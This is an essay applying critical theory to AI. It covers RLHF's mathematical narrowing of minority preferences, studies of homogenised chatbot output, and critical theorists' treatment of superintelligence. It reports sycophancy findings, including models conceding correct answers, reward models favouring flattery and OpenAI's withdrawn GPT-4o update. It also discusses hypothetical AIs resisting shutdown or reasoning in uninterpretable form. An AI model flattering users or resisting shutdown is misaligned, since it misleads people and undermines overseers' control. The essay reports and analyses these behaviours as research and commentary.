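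*Reify This*, which Weatherby wrote with Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht for The Ideas Letter in 2026, accuses AI researchers themselves of reification. Its main example is an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers recorded the numbers inside Claude as it processed text and trained a second network to find recurring patterns in them. One pattern appeared whenever the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers kept that pattern artificially high and asked Claude what it was, Claude replied that it was the bridge. The researchers called such patterns concepts and had Claude label them.

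Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht compare this to Spearman's general intelligence, which psychologists came to treat as the cause of the test scores it summarised. They point out that the automatic labels are often nonsense. In a later experiment by other researchers, the words "Homer takes us on an epic journey" were labelled "numeric values and related words".

The complaint about labels is fair, but the comparison with Spearman leaves out the most important part of the experiment. Anthropic's researchers strengthened the pattern and Claude's behaviour changed, whereas Spearman could not raise a person's general intelligence and watch the scores rise. Scientists ordinarily use this kind of intervention to tell a cause from a correlation, though this one proves nothing about the millions of other patterns.

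The essay is stronger on the people who use chatbots. Allan Brooks, a father in Toronto, came to believe during three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had founded a new branch of mathematics. The chatbot had told him he was "tapping into one of the deepest tensions between math and physical reality". Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht argue that seeing through one such idea doesn't help much, because the chatbot keeps producing connections that feel like discoveries. They add that normal science can't correct this, but in mathematics it can, because a proof-checker rejects a bad proof. Their worry is well founded where no comparable check exists, as with an account of why somebody lost her job.

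### Is the fear only reification?

*The Man, The Artist, The Machine* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis by Sifan Chen, concludes that people fear AI by mistake, because they take social relations for a machine with a life of its own. Chen combines Lukács with Horkheimer and Adorno's critique of reason and Benjamin's idea of a mimetic faculty, the human gift for seeing and producing likenesses. On this account, AI mimics the conditions under which we think we see a consciousness, and we read our own meanings into its mathematics. Anxiety about AI "is not a response to the technology itself" but to the human relations that have hardened inside it. In Chen's view, we find AI alien because we don't recognise ourselves in what we have made.

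This may well explain why some people find chatbots uncanny, but as a general account of the fear it offers a false choice between fearing the technology and fearing the social relation behind it. A weaver in a nineteenth-century mill might have hated her loom because it stood for her employer's power over her, and also feared that the belt would take her arm off. The belt had no guard because the owner wanted to save money, but recognising the social relation did not make the belt any safer. Chen also describes the workings of these systems as "fundamentally opaque", which is a reason to fear the technology itself, because people who can't tell what a system is computing can't be sure what it will do.

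Lukács's theory doesn't require Chen's conclusion. He thought reification was more than an error, since people who understand that the market is made of social relations still have to pay rent. A financial crash consists entirely of relations between people, yet it ruins them. Farrell and Shalizi's comparison to markets and bureaucracies is therefore not very reassuring, because both regularly produce results that none of their members wanted. A system can be dangerous without being a self-motivated agent if it pursues its target by means nobody foresaw.

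Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer leave more room for justified fear. *Why We Fear AI* (Blix and Glimmer, 2025) starts from the boardroom of an oil company, whose directors are not free to stop pursuing profit because the market would replace them with people who continued. The drive for profit is thus a will that belongs to no one. People can hardly imagine such a will, so when a machine begins to talk, they attribute it to the machine. Blix and Glimmer read the story of a superintelligence that turns the earth into paper clips as a story about capital, told by people who blame the tool. In their view, such stories grip us because they reveal something real about life under capitalism, though they can also hide how it works. In *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, Villarreal (2025) criticizes the book from the left for relying too much on familiar theory to allow a broader discussion of AI.

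Blix and Glimmer are right that the two cases are alike, but the likeness also supports the people they criticise. If a company made up of people with consciences can harm everyone by pursuing one number, it is reasonable to worry about a machine that pursues one number and has no conscience. Blix and Glimmer grant that AI has properties of its own as a tool, besides serving capital's drive for profit. The drive for profit explains why a company would release such a machine too early, but not why training gave it the wrong target.

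## Is generative AI a new culture industry?

The entertainment business is a useful comparison for a machine trained on the wrong target, because it designs its products to win measurable approval. Horkheimer and Adorno named it the culture industry while in exile in California during the Second World War. Critics have recently applied their account to generative AI, which produces text, images, music or video on request. Their account of cartoons and hit songs fits chatbots better than one might expect, though not always for the reasons the critics give.

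### The thesis of 1944

Adorno and Horkheimer (1944), in *The Culture Industry*, a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, describe film, radio and magazines as a single system, "uniform as a whole and in every part". They say its producers assemble works from stock parts. A film's opening gives away its ending, and a listener who hears the first notes of a hit can guess the rest and "feel flattered when it does come". Studios avoid anything untried and distrust scripts that aren't based on a bestseller. In a 1941 essay on popular music, Adorno, writing with George Simpson, wrote that the chorus of a hit has thirty-two bars and a range of one octave and one note, and that hits come in standard types, such as songs about mother, home or a lost girl.

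Standard goods sell better if they seem different from one another, so the industry adds what Adorno and Horkheimer call pseudo-individuality. Their examples include the lock of hair that falls over a film star's eye. They compare such marks of individuality to Yale locks, which differ by fractions of a millimetre.

The culture industry treats its audience as part of its material. Researchers sort people by income into coloured areas on a chart, and the studios make something for each group. "Something is provided for all so that none may escape," as Adorno and Horkheimer put it. They argue that the industry shapes the demand its defenders say it only satisfies. They don't deny that people want its products, but they say the industry "submits to the vote which it has itself inspired", because its earlier products taught the audience what to expect.

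This reply is hard to test. Horkheimer and Adorno treat the public's enthusiasm as part of the system, and at the end of the chapter they add that people feel compelled to buy the products even when they see through them. Neither liking nor disliking the products could then count against the theory. Supporting it would require showing that the products are alike and that people's wishes come from them. The first claim is much easier to check for a language model than for Hollywood, since a researcher can ask a model for the same story a thousand times.

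### A machine for variations

The Marxist writer Tomasz Konicz begins his March 2024 essay *AI and The Culture Industry* with a graphic artist at a ten-person mobile game company. After the company adopted an image generator, creating a character took two or three days instead of several weeks, and the artist mostly touched up the results. The film producer Tyler Perry paused an $800 million studio expansion after seeing a demonstration of OpenAI's video generator Sora.

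Konicz thinks AI suits the culture industry because the industry has always needed endless variations on what already exists, not originality, and a model trained on existing works can supply them. Human workers were always a risk because they put their own experience into what they made. For example, a monster in a horror game might reflect working conditions at the studio. Konicz expects AI to remove this last trace of subversion, and eventually to generate a personal film each evening from the viewer's online data.

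The economic argument is plausible, but the claim that machine-made culture has no subtext is implausible, because a model trained on human writing repeats what the writers took for granted. This is why Weatherby thinks its output is worth studying for ideology. Konicz's view that nothing new can come from such systems has also become harder to defend now that models prove open conjectures. These proofs are weaker evidence about novels, because no program can check whether a novel has succeeded.

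In *Relentless reason is our only weapon against the machines*, the philosopher Vangelis Giannakakis worries more about optimisation than about imitation. Giannakakis accepts optimisation as a tool in medicine or engineering but objects when efficiency and predictability become the standard for judging culture. Optimisation is a better starting point than imitation for thinking about chatbots, because developers do optimise them for approval, using a procedure that anyone can work through on paper.

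### How 60 percent becomes 98 percent

A film studio sees its ticket sales and has to guess what people liked. Developers who use RLHF can calculate it from raters' choices.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and 60 percent of raters prefer A. Developers first train a second network, the reward model, to score each answer. In the standard model of preferences, the share of raters who choose A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*gap*)), where *gap* is A's score minus B's. To reproduce the 60 percent, the gap has to be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

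They then train the language model to earn the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty keeps it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. If β is the penalty's weight, the best solution is:

odds of A after training = odds of A before × exp(0.41/β)

The odds before were even, so they drop out. With β = 1, the new odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model gives A 60 percent of the time, just as the raters would. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98 percent of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. For a model that starts out even, the formula gives these shares of answer A:

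| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Without any penalty, the model would always give the answer most raters prefer, even if the majority were only 51 percent. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". It also shows that training with β = 1 matches the raters' preferences only if the original model gives both answers equally often. If the original model gave A 20 percent of the time, training with β = 1 would raise this to only 27 percent, although 60 percent of raters prefer A.

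So a divided public can get a nearly uniform product even if nobody has bad taste or wants to manipulate the public. The 40 percent who prefer B lose because the model scores best by always giving the answer with the slightly higher average score. Training can even remove variety that nobody objects to. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, raters are nearly indifferent between two synonyms, but the trained model would almost always use the same one.

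The calculation describes the end point of training, but developers usually stop earlier. It also covers only one question, whereas a real model can learn to answer different people differently. Sharpening a majority is useful when there is a right answer. If 60 percent of raters spot the correct diagnosis, patients want the model to give it every time. Sharpening does damage when it treats a difference in taste as a measurement error.

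The score also does not reflect repetition across answers, because each rater compares two at a time. Slocum and colleagues trained a small model on raters' preferences and asked it for stories about a doctor, and it kept naming her Amelia. A rater who likes one of these stories cannot tell that the name recurs in others.

The formula also takes the raters' preferences as given, while Adorno and Horkheimer's main claim is about where preferences come from. Raters do seem to prefer familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they tend to favour text to which the original model already gave a high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Adorno and Horkheimer would blame a lifetime of mass culture for this, but familiar phrases are also easier to read, and the ratings don't distinguish between these explanations.

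### How alike are the answers?

Characters' names provide a simple measure of standardisation. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) draws on 44,782 stories in four languages, generated by 20 models using eight methods. With an ordinary prompt, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a first name 7.3 percent of the time. Elara and Elias were among the most common names. When the researchers banned the twenty most common names, the models repeated new ones, and one model produced 78 characters called Zorvath in about 200 stories. This is close to pseudo-individuality, since a request for something different led to another standard product. But the repetition was also easy to reduce. When the models proposed several sets of names and a program favoured those that had appeared least often, the figure fell to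 0.4 percent.

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), is the best-known study of sameness across companies. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a product description, and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. They then converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba, asked for a motto about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

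Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that Jiang and colleagues had used too lenient a baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with answers to unrelated requests, whose similarity is about 0.11, and any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent exceeded 0.8. In the original study, at least 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, so the answers do converge, but less than the first comparison implied.

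AI output can be strikingly uniform. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers included a river. People might choose a river too, since the comparison is at least as old as Heraclitus, but nobody knows how many would. The researchers tried to find out in a small pilot study, but suspected that most of the "human" answers they had paid for came from AI. The evidence for plots is better. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Weijia Xu and others that found human plots to be seven to nine times as diverse as machine plots.

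### Is RLHF to blame?

Raters' preferences are only partly responsible, because models also lose variety in the earlier stage of training, on example answers. To train on the preferences, developers often use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model but has the same ideal solution. Researchers can compare the stages in OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the intermediate versions. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that diversity fell at every stage in the 7-billion-parameter model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures how many continuations are open to a model when it writes stories. In the 7-billion model, training on example answers cut this measure by 42.3 percent and training on preferences cut it by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion model, the reductions were 14.9 percent and 25.6 percent, respectively.

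Other comparisons also find large early losses of diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), one line of models lost 62 percent of its diversity when trained on example answers and another lost 38 percent, though both ended up with similar diversity. According to *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), answers to open-ended questions are already strikingly similar after this stage. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Sil Hamilton and David Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

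Konicz's explanation that the machine varies what it received therefore accounts for some of the sameness, and the raters' majority accounts for some of the rest. Neither makes sameness inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that with some models and datasets the output is more varied than the text it should match.

### Flattery

Flattery is more directly connected to approval. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five assistants. When a user doubted its answer and asked if it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. The researchers also used Claude 2's reward model to score replies to people who believed one of 266 common misconceptions. It ranked a flattering reply above a brief truthful one 95 percent of the time. For the hardest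 misconceptions, it ranked the flattering reply above even a helpful explanation of the truth in 45 percent of cases. The incentive to flatter remains, though these models are long obsolete.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised almost anything users said, then withdrew it within days. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but users in trials seemed to like the new version.

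In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the 11 AI models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who used a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

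This is the best evidence that a product can influence the ratings people give it. The flattering model made people less likely to question their own judgement, and they then rated it more highly. A developer who trained on those ratings would get a more flattering model, although the experiments were too short to show whether people's tastes change over years.

### Tailoring, tinkering and jazz

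Flattery also creates a difficulty for the 1944 thesis, because it gives different people different answers. Adorno and Horkheimer contrasted the telephone, which let the subscriber speak, with radio, which turned everyone into listeners to the same programmes. Chatbot users can talk back and get a text that nobody else has seen. Some of this fits the thesis as pseudo-individuality. If a thousand people each receive a personal bedtime story and the heroine is usually called Elara, only the details are personal. But a person who asks how to appeal against her eviction needs an answer based on her own facts, and when she gets one, the individuality is real. Calling every tailored answer a disguised standard product would make the thesis impossible to refute again.

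Another objection is that anybody with the skill and equipment can retrain a model with downloadable weights to suit an unusual taste. Private broadcasters had no such freedom in 1944. So far, however, openness alone has not produced variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined answers from 43 somewhat older open-weight models, and 90.2 percent of the answers contained the river.

Many users also treat the output as raw material for their own work. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be more creative, but these stories also resembled one another more, which no writer could have noticed from their own story alone. Users can do better by prompting the model for more original work. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for the work of a poet known for startling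 imagery, the most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, though the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

Adorno's record on jazz is a reason for caution about all such judgements. In *Why Did Adorno "Hate" Jazz?*, Witkin (2000) recounts that Adorno dismissed the music and everything its admirers claimed for it, even its black origins. He heard the standard thirty-two-bar form and took improvisation for decoration. But Charlie Parker's "Ornithology" (1946) sets a new melody to the chords of a thirty-two-bar show song. Works that share a form can differ in content, as sonnets do. The first Hivemind comparison had a similar flaw to Adorno's argument, because it counted similarity that came from answering the same request as evidence of a shared mind.

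### One fault, two conclusions

Alignment researchers study the same fault. Jiang and colleagues list the narrowing of human thought among the long-term risks of AI, and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a paper on AI safety, borrows from queer theory to analyse it. They usually conclude that developers should change the training. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model near the original and one that rewards variety. With suitable weights, the model's answers could in principle match the split among raters, as far as the original model's tendencies allow. In practice, quality fell when they pushed variety that far, so they recommend a compromise. Xiao and colleagues also changed the penalty and, by their own measure, brought two small models 29 and 41 percent closer to the reward model's preferences.

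Readers of Adorno and Horkheimer conclude instead that the problem is making culture to satisfy a market, and that a company which learned to sell variety would still decide what people could choose from. Commercial incentives support this view, since people return to a chatbot that flatters them and its owner may lose customers by making it flatter them less. Someone also has to decide how much weight a minority's taste should get, and at present a handful of companies do. But changing the owner would not be enough, because a public broadcaster that trained an assistant on its viewers' votes with β at 0.1 would also turn a 60 percent preference into 98 percent of the assistant's answers.

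## How far does critical theory neglect superintelligence?

Readers of Adorno and alignment researchers study the same fault in the training of chatbots, but they have much less in common on superintelligence, which many critical theorists leave out or dismiss. Leaving it out isn't always neglect, since someone who studies how companies treat data workers has no need to speculate about machines that don't exist yet. The charge of neglect is fairer against an author who sets out to explain what AI is and what it threatens.

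### Ten works from 2019 to 2026

Waelen, Pasquinelli, Mühlhoff, Weatherby, Innerarity, and Blix and Glimmer wrote six of the main works. Four others come closer to the subject of superintelligence. *Inhuman Power*, by Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019), is a Marxist book about AI and the future of capitalism. Garrison Lovely's 2024 cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, summarised in Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, is about human survival. The other two are essays from 2026, Naked Punch's *AI and Constitutive Power* and Portella's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* in the art journal e-flux. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that could handle roughly any intellectual task a person can.

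| Treatment of superintelligence | Works |
|---|---|
| Silent or nearly so | Waelen's *Why AI ethics is a critical theory* (2022); the closing chapter of Pasquinelli's *The Eye of the Master* (2023) |
| Dismissive in a sentence | Mühlhoff's *The Ethics of AI* (2025); Weatherby, discussing *Language Machines* (2025) |
| Critical of the talk about it | Innerarity's *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2025); Blix and Glimmer's *Why We Fear AI* (2025); Portella's essay (2026) |
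| Engaged with the risk | Dyer-Witheford and colleagues (2019); Lovely's cover story (2024); the Naked Punch essay (2026) |

Ten works are too few to show what percentage of critical theory neglects superintelligence, especially when the list deliberately includes exceptions. Searching them for keywords is also a crude test. Pasquinelli's closing chapter traces AI from assembly lines to foundation models without using the words "superintelligence", "AGI", "alignment" or "existential", and Portella uses "alignment" only once, in quotation marks. But Innerarity worries about machines replacing human decision-makers, a concern that can be expressed without any of those words.

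Authors who don't discuss superintelligence may still know of the idea. As early as 2016, in e-flux's *Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning*, Pasquinelli mocked Californian engineers for fearing that machines would wake up. *AI as a Measure of Human Intelligence*, Pasquinelli's essay for the magazine Electra, gives superintelligence one sentence and a footnote to Bostrom. In the next sentence, Pasquinelli describes AI instead as "a mechanisation of the average intelligence of a given society".

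That is a poor reason for confidence, because an average can be much better than the individual answers that go into it. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. A language model also learns to continue a mathematician's notes as a mathematician would, rather than giving everyone the average answer. Pasquinelli concedes part of this in the same essay, where he calls AI "superhuman" because it embodies a whole culture.

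### What researchers have counted

Nobody seems to have measured how often critical theorists mention superintelligence. The closest study is *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, by Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren (2024). In June 2023 they searched the Scopus database for publications that combined AI with terms such as "critical theory", "feminism" or "decolonial". From 1,212 results they kept 300 full articles, totalling about 2.6 million words, and used a program to group them by vocabulary. In the 95 articles most concerned with capital, labour and surveillance, "capitalism" or "capitalist" appeared an average of 16 times per article, compared with about 4 times in the others. "Bias" appeared an average of 3 times per article in that group and 14 times in the others.

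Ericson and colleagues counted 24 such terms, and none of them concerned superintelligence, AGI, alignment or existential risk. The choice of terms reflects what three scholars of the field considered central to it, but the 300 articles may still discuss these subjects. Anyone who asked them for the list of articles could search for the missing terms in an afternoon. The articles are also old by the standards of AI, since they appeared no later than seven months after ChatGPT.

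The study's concluding discussion comes surprisingly close to the subject of superintelligence risk. It describes generative models as "inherently inscrutable" and says nobody really understands how they work or fail, which is much the same observation that alignment researchers start from.

The way scholars define the field partly explains its silence on superintelligence. *Eyeing up the master's tools*, Nyrup's (2024) review of Pasquinelli's book, describes critical AI studies as research that uncovers harms and injustices from AI technologies. The Marxist part of the field is also tiny, so it will leave many subjects untouched. Ericson and colleagues roughly estimate that only 0.7 percent of publications on AI in the social sciences and humanities mention Marx or capitalism in their title, abstract or keywords.

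Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a related divide, the one between AI safety, which includes alignment, and AI ethics, which draws partly on critical theory. In 6,442 papers from twelve computer science conferences, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Yet 51 percent of the authors with at least two papers had used key terms from both, so many researchers evidently know the other field's vocabulary.

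The neglect is mutual. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. A critical theorist would therefore find little in most of these papers about who builds dangerous machines and why. The review left out books, blogs and preprints, where much of the debate takes place, so it too gives a partial picture.

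### Could a machine be a worker?

*Inhuman Power*, published more than three years before ChatGPT came out, opens with a Vancouver start-up that hoped to build robots with general intelligence. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues write that this ambition would be easy to dismiss if the firm weren't competing with some of the world's most powerful capitalists, including the backers of OpenAI and DeepMind.

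Khreiche (2020) explains in *Book Review* that Dyer-Witheford and colleagues object to two habits on the left. Some critics "minimise" AI by pointing to the people who still do the work behind the screen, as Astra Taylor did in a 2018 essay. Others, such as Aaron Bastani, "maximise" it and expect automation to free everyone from drudgery. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues think nobody knows how far the technology will go, and that this uncertainty ought to produce "political vertigo".

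Their third chapter asks whether an AGI or superintelligence could itself labour and create value. This matters in Marx's theory because a machine passes on to its products only the value that went into making it, and all new value comes from labour. Suppose a worker labours for eight hours a day, and the goods she lives on take five hours to produce. Her employer keeps the value of the other three. If an ordinary machine replaces her, that surplus disappears. An economy with no workers would therefore have no surplus value, which Marx considered the source of all profit. But suppose the replacement counts as a worker, and its electricity and upkeep take one hour to produce. The employer now keeps the value of seven hours, and capitalism can continue without people.

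Marx reserved labour for human beings, arguing that even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, imagines the house before building it. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues challenge this kind of assumption with animal studies and AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. They conclude that AGI, if it came, might make humanity "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital".

People who had lost their livelihoods to such a machine would hardly care whether it created value or merely transferred it. The chapter matters more because it takes seriously an economy that no longer needs human beings, at a time when most critics were pointing out how much AI still depended on people. The danger it describes, however, comes from capital. The introduction calls AI "the power of autonomous capital", and according to the publisher's description of *Inhuman Power*, only a communist revolution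 can save humanity from becoming obsolete. This resembles gradual disempowerment much more than a machine that turns against its owners.

### A cover story and an essay

Lovely spent five months on the Jacobin article and consulted about three dozen people, including Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research. Some of Lovely's friends on the left say that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. In Obsolete, Lovely calls this "not exactly reassuring", because a more capable and ruthless optimiser would do more damage.

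Bostrom's machine would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, and Lovely makes the good point that its owners might resist too, because a model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence. Shutting it down might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. A Marxist could hardly object to this argument, which gives the left its own reason to take the problem seriously.

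The Naked Punch essay accuses the humanities of being "asleep at the wheel". It first criticizes two texts about geopolitics. In one, the scenario *Europe 2031*, AI models stop reasoning in English in August 2028 and switch to long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret. The scenario then returns to the rivalry between states without addressing whether the models still do what those states want. The other text is a book by Nicholas Zamiska and Alexander Karp, the head of the software company Palantir. They call for guardrails around AI but offer no method for building them.

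The essay also criticises Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have. It draws on Walter Benjamin's argument that a legal order cannot justify the violence that founded it. On this view, a model could revolt against its constitution, as peoples have revolted against theirs. But citizens have desires before anyone writes them a constitution, whereas Anthropic uses the document in training to shape what Claude wants, which weakens the comparison. Benjamin's theory can't settle whether that training works.

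The essay ends up agreeing with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that no human design will keep ever-improving models safe. The essay calls their argument conclusive but doesn't defend it. Still, it is the only one of the ten works to apply critical theory to a machine that rejects its makers' aims. Lovely's article is journalism, and *Inhuman Power* is mainly about capital.

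### Disbelief in the technology

The simplest reason to ignore superintelligence is the belief that nobody is close to building it, which amounts to rejecting the first step of Bostrom's argument. Scholars seldom defend this belief at length. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), hardly any academic publication argues systematically against concern about existential risk from AI.

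Portella wrote in June 2026 that AI models can't reason "in any meaningful sense of the term" and that progress towards human-level intelligence had faltered. Portella's evidence includes the disappointing release of GPT-5, but GPT-5 had come out ten months earlier, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released stronger models since. Five months after the essay, Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

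Dan Kagan-Kans thinks that much of the left shares this disbelief and got it from one academic source. His February 2026 article for the AI newsletter Transformer, *The left is missing out on AI*, quotes The New Republic's statement that chatbots "simply 'predict' the next word" and the novelist Cory Doctorow's description of AI as a "spicy autocomplete machine". In autumn 2025 the magazine n+1 predicted that improvement would stall, a few weeks before three companies released much better models.

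Kagan-Kans traces these remarks to the linguist Emily Bender. In a 2021 paper, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that such a system strings words together according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. Kagan-Kans replies that a simple description of a mechanism doesn't show that its effects are small. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, but it has large effects because of how it absorbs heat.

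The analogy is good, but his evidence is a selection of quotations, and he relies too much on the money invested in AI. Investors also put billions into cryptocurrencies. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who rejects the autocomplete view, told him that the technology industry had lost its credibility because of this history.

The journalist Brian Merchant answered in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points out that polls show Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions have stopped data centres, and that the public supported the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly over AI. He suspects that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate.

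Both could be right, because a movement can win votes while misjudging a technology. Merchant also doesn't deny that AI works. In a conversation on the Carnegie Endowment's website, he says he "would definitely not go so far" as to call it useless, and grants that it can write code.

In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy, who works for the progressive campaign group TechEquity, mostly sides with Kagan-Kans but thinks it doesn't matter politically whether AGI is near. That is true of a law against automated bosses, which workers need in either case, but legislators can't decide which tests a company must run before it releases a model without a view of what the model might do. Some left-wing politicians already have such a view. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on new data centres in 2026 "to ensure the safety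 of humanity".

The dispute is little evidence of what critical theorists think, because Kagan-Kans quotes magazines, a podcast host and a novelist, and Bender is a computational linguist. Evidence about theorists has to come from their own work, and some of it does point to disbelief. Ericson and colleagues complain of "unjustified hype" and say that corporate marketing hides how poorly AI systems work. According to NomadIT, a 2026 conference panel on critical AI studies invited critiques that "demystify" the industry's "enchanted stories about AI's capabilities".

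But some of the theorists have reasons for disbelieving in superintelligence that don't come from Bender. Weatherby dismisses it even though he rejects Bender's view of language, and Pasquinelli argues from the history of statistics. Refuting Bender's claim that language models are "stochastic parrots" would therefore not refute either position.

### Meaning and capability

Bender's argument is about what a model can understand. In a passage Kagan-Kans quotes, she says that language modelling uses only form as training data and so "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Form here is the text itself, and meaning links the text to something outside it.

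In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this with a story about a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. After listening for long enough, the octopus can impersonate one of the islanders in small talk. Then the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick and has no useful advice.

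The story combines the claim that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, which follows from the definition of meaning, with the prediction that it will therefore fail when the questions get hard. For language models, that prediction has mostly turned out to be wrong, since they now give usable advice about many things they have never encountered. A defender can reply that the advice still means nothing to the model. But if a model can succeed anyway, we can't use its lack of understanding to predict what it will be able to do.

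The premise about training has weakened too. Developers now train models on images as well as text, and they reward a model when its program passes a test, so training depends on both what people wrote and whether the program works. Bender could say that a test result is only more form, but then it is hard to think of any evidence a machine could receive that would count as anything else.

Danger doesn't require understanding either. An AI agent that issues a command to delete a hospital's records will delete them whether or not it understands the word "delete". The argument for existential risk, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states it, is that a superintelligent system might have preferences that conflict with human existence and would be able to act on them. This argument works just as well for a system that reliably steers events towards some outcome, as a chess program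 steers towards checkmate, even if only a being that understands things can have preferences in the full sense.

Bender et al.'s *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) warned, among other things, that people would trust fluent text that nobody meant. The models' lack of understanding was a reason for alarm, and it should have remained one for readers who went on to conclude that AI didn't matter. Portella keeps some of that alarm. He denies that the models can reason, but he fears "a planetary-scale hell on autopilot", in which algorithms take over "without ever waking up". Bostrom's argument about superintelligence doesn't require a conscious machine either.

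## Why do critical theorists distrust forecasts of superintelligence?

A critical theorist could accept everything AI models can now do and still refuse to discuss superintelligence, because it lies in the future. Critical theory's reluctance to describe the future is much older than AI. Recent critics add that people who forecast superintelligence treat a political choice as inevitable, attract the money that makes their predictions come true, and pass off opinions as measurements.

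### Recipes and images

In 1873 Marx replied to a reviewer who had complained that *Capital* only analysed the present, saying he had no intention of writing recipes for the cook-shops of the future. Earlier socialists such as Charles Fourier had planned ideal communities in detail, and Marx thought that the people who changed society would have to design its institutions themselves.

Adorno made this restraint almost a rule. In *Negative Dialectics* (1966), he compared it to the biblical ban on images of God and held that a materialist should not depict utopia. People who have grown up under domination can imagine a free society only with the ideas they learned there, so their picture of it is likely to resemble the present society with a few improvements.

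In the same years, members of a new profession, futurology, were describing the future in detail. Herman Kahn, formerly a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation close to the military, published lists of inventions he expected by 2000. Habermas cited one of them in his 1968 essay on technology because it included new techniques for controlling people's behaviour. He objected that when technical progress seems to dictate what a government must do, citizens have nothing left to decide. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces today's talk of superintelligence to the same Cold War setting, particularly RAND.

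The restraint still allows some predictions. Marx refused to draw up blueprints for socialism, but he predicted falling profits and recurring crises. Adorno's ban covers depictions of utopia, not of catastrophe. He wrote in the same book that no universal history leads from savagery to humanity, but that one does lead from the slingshot to the megaton bomb.

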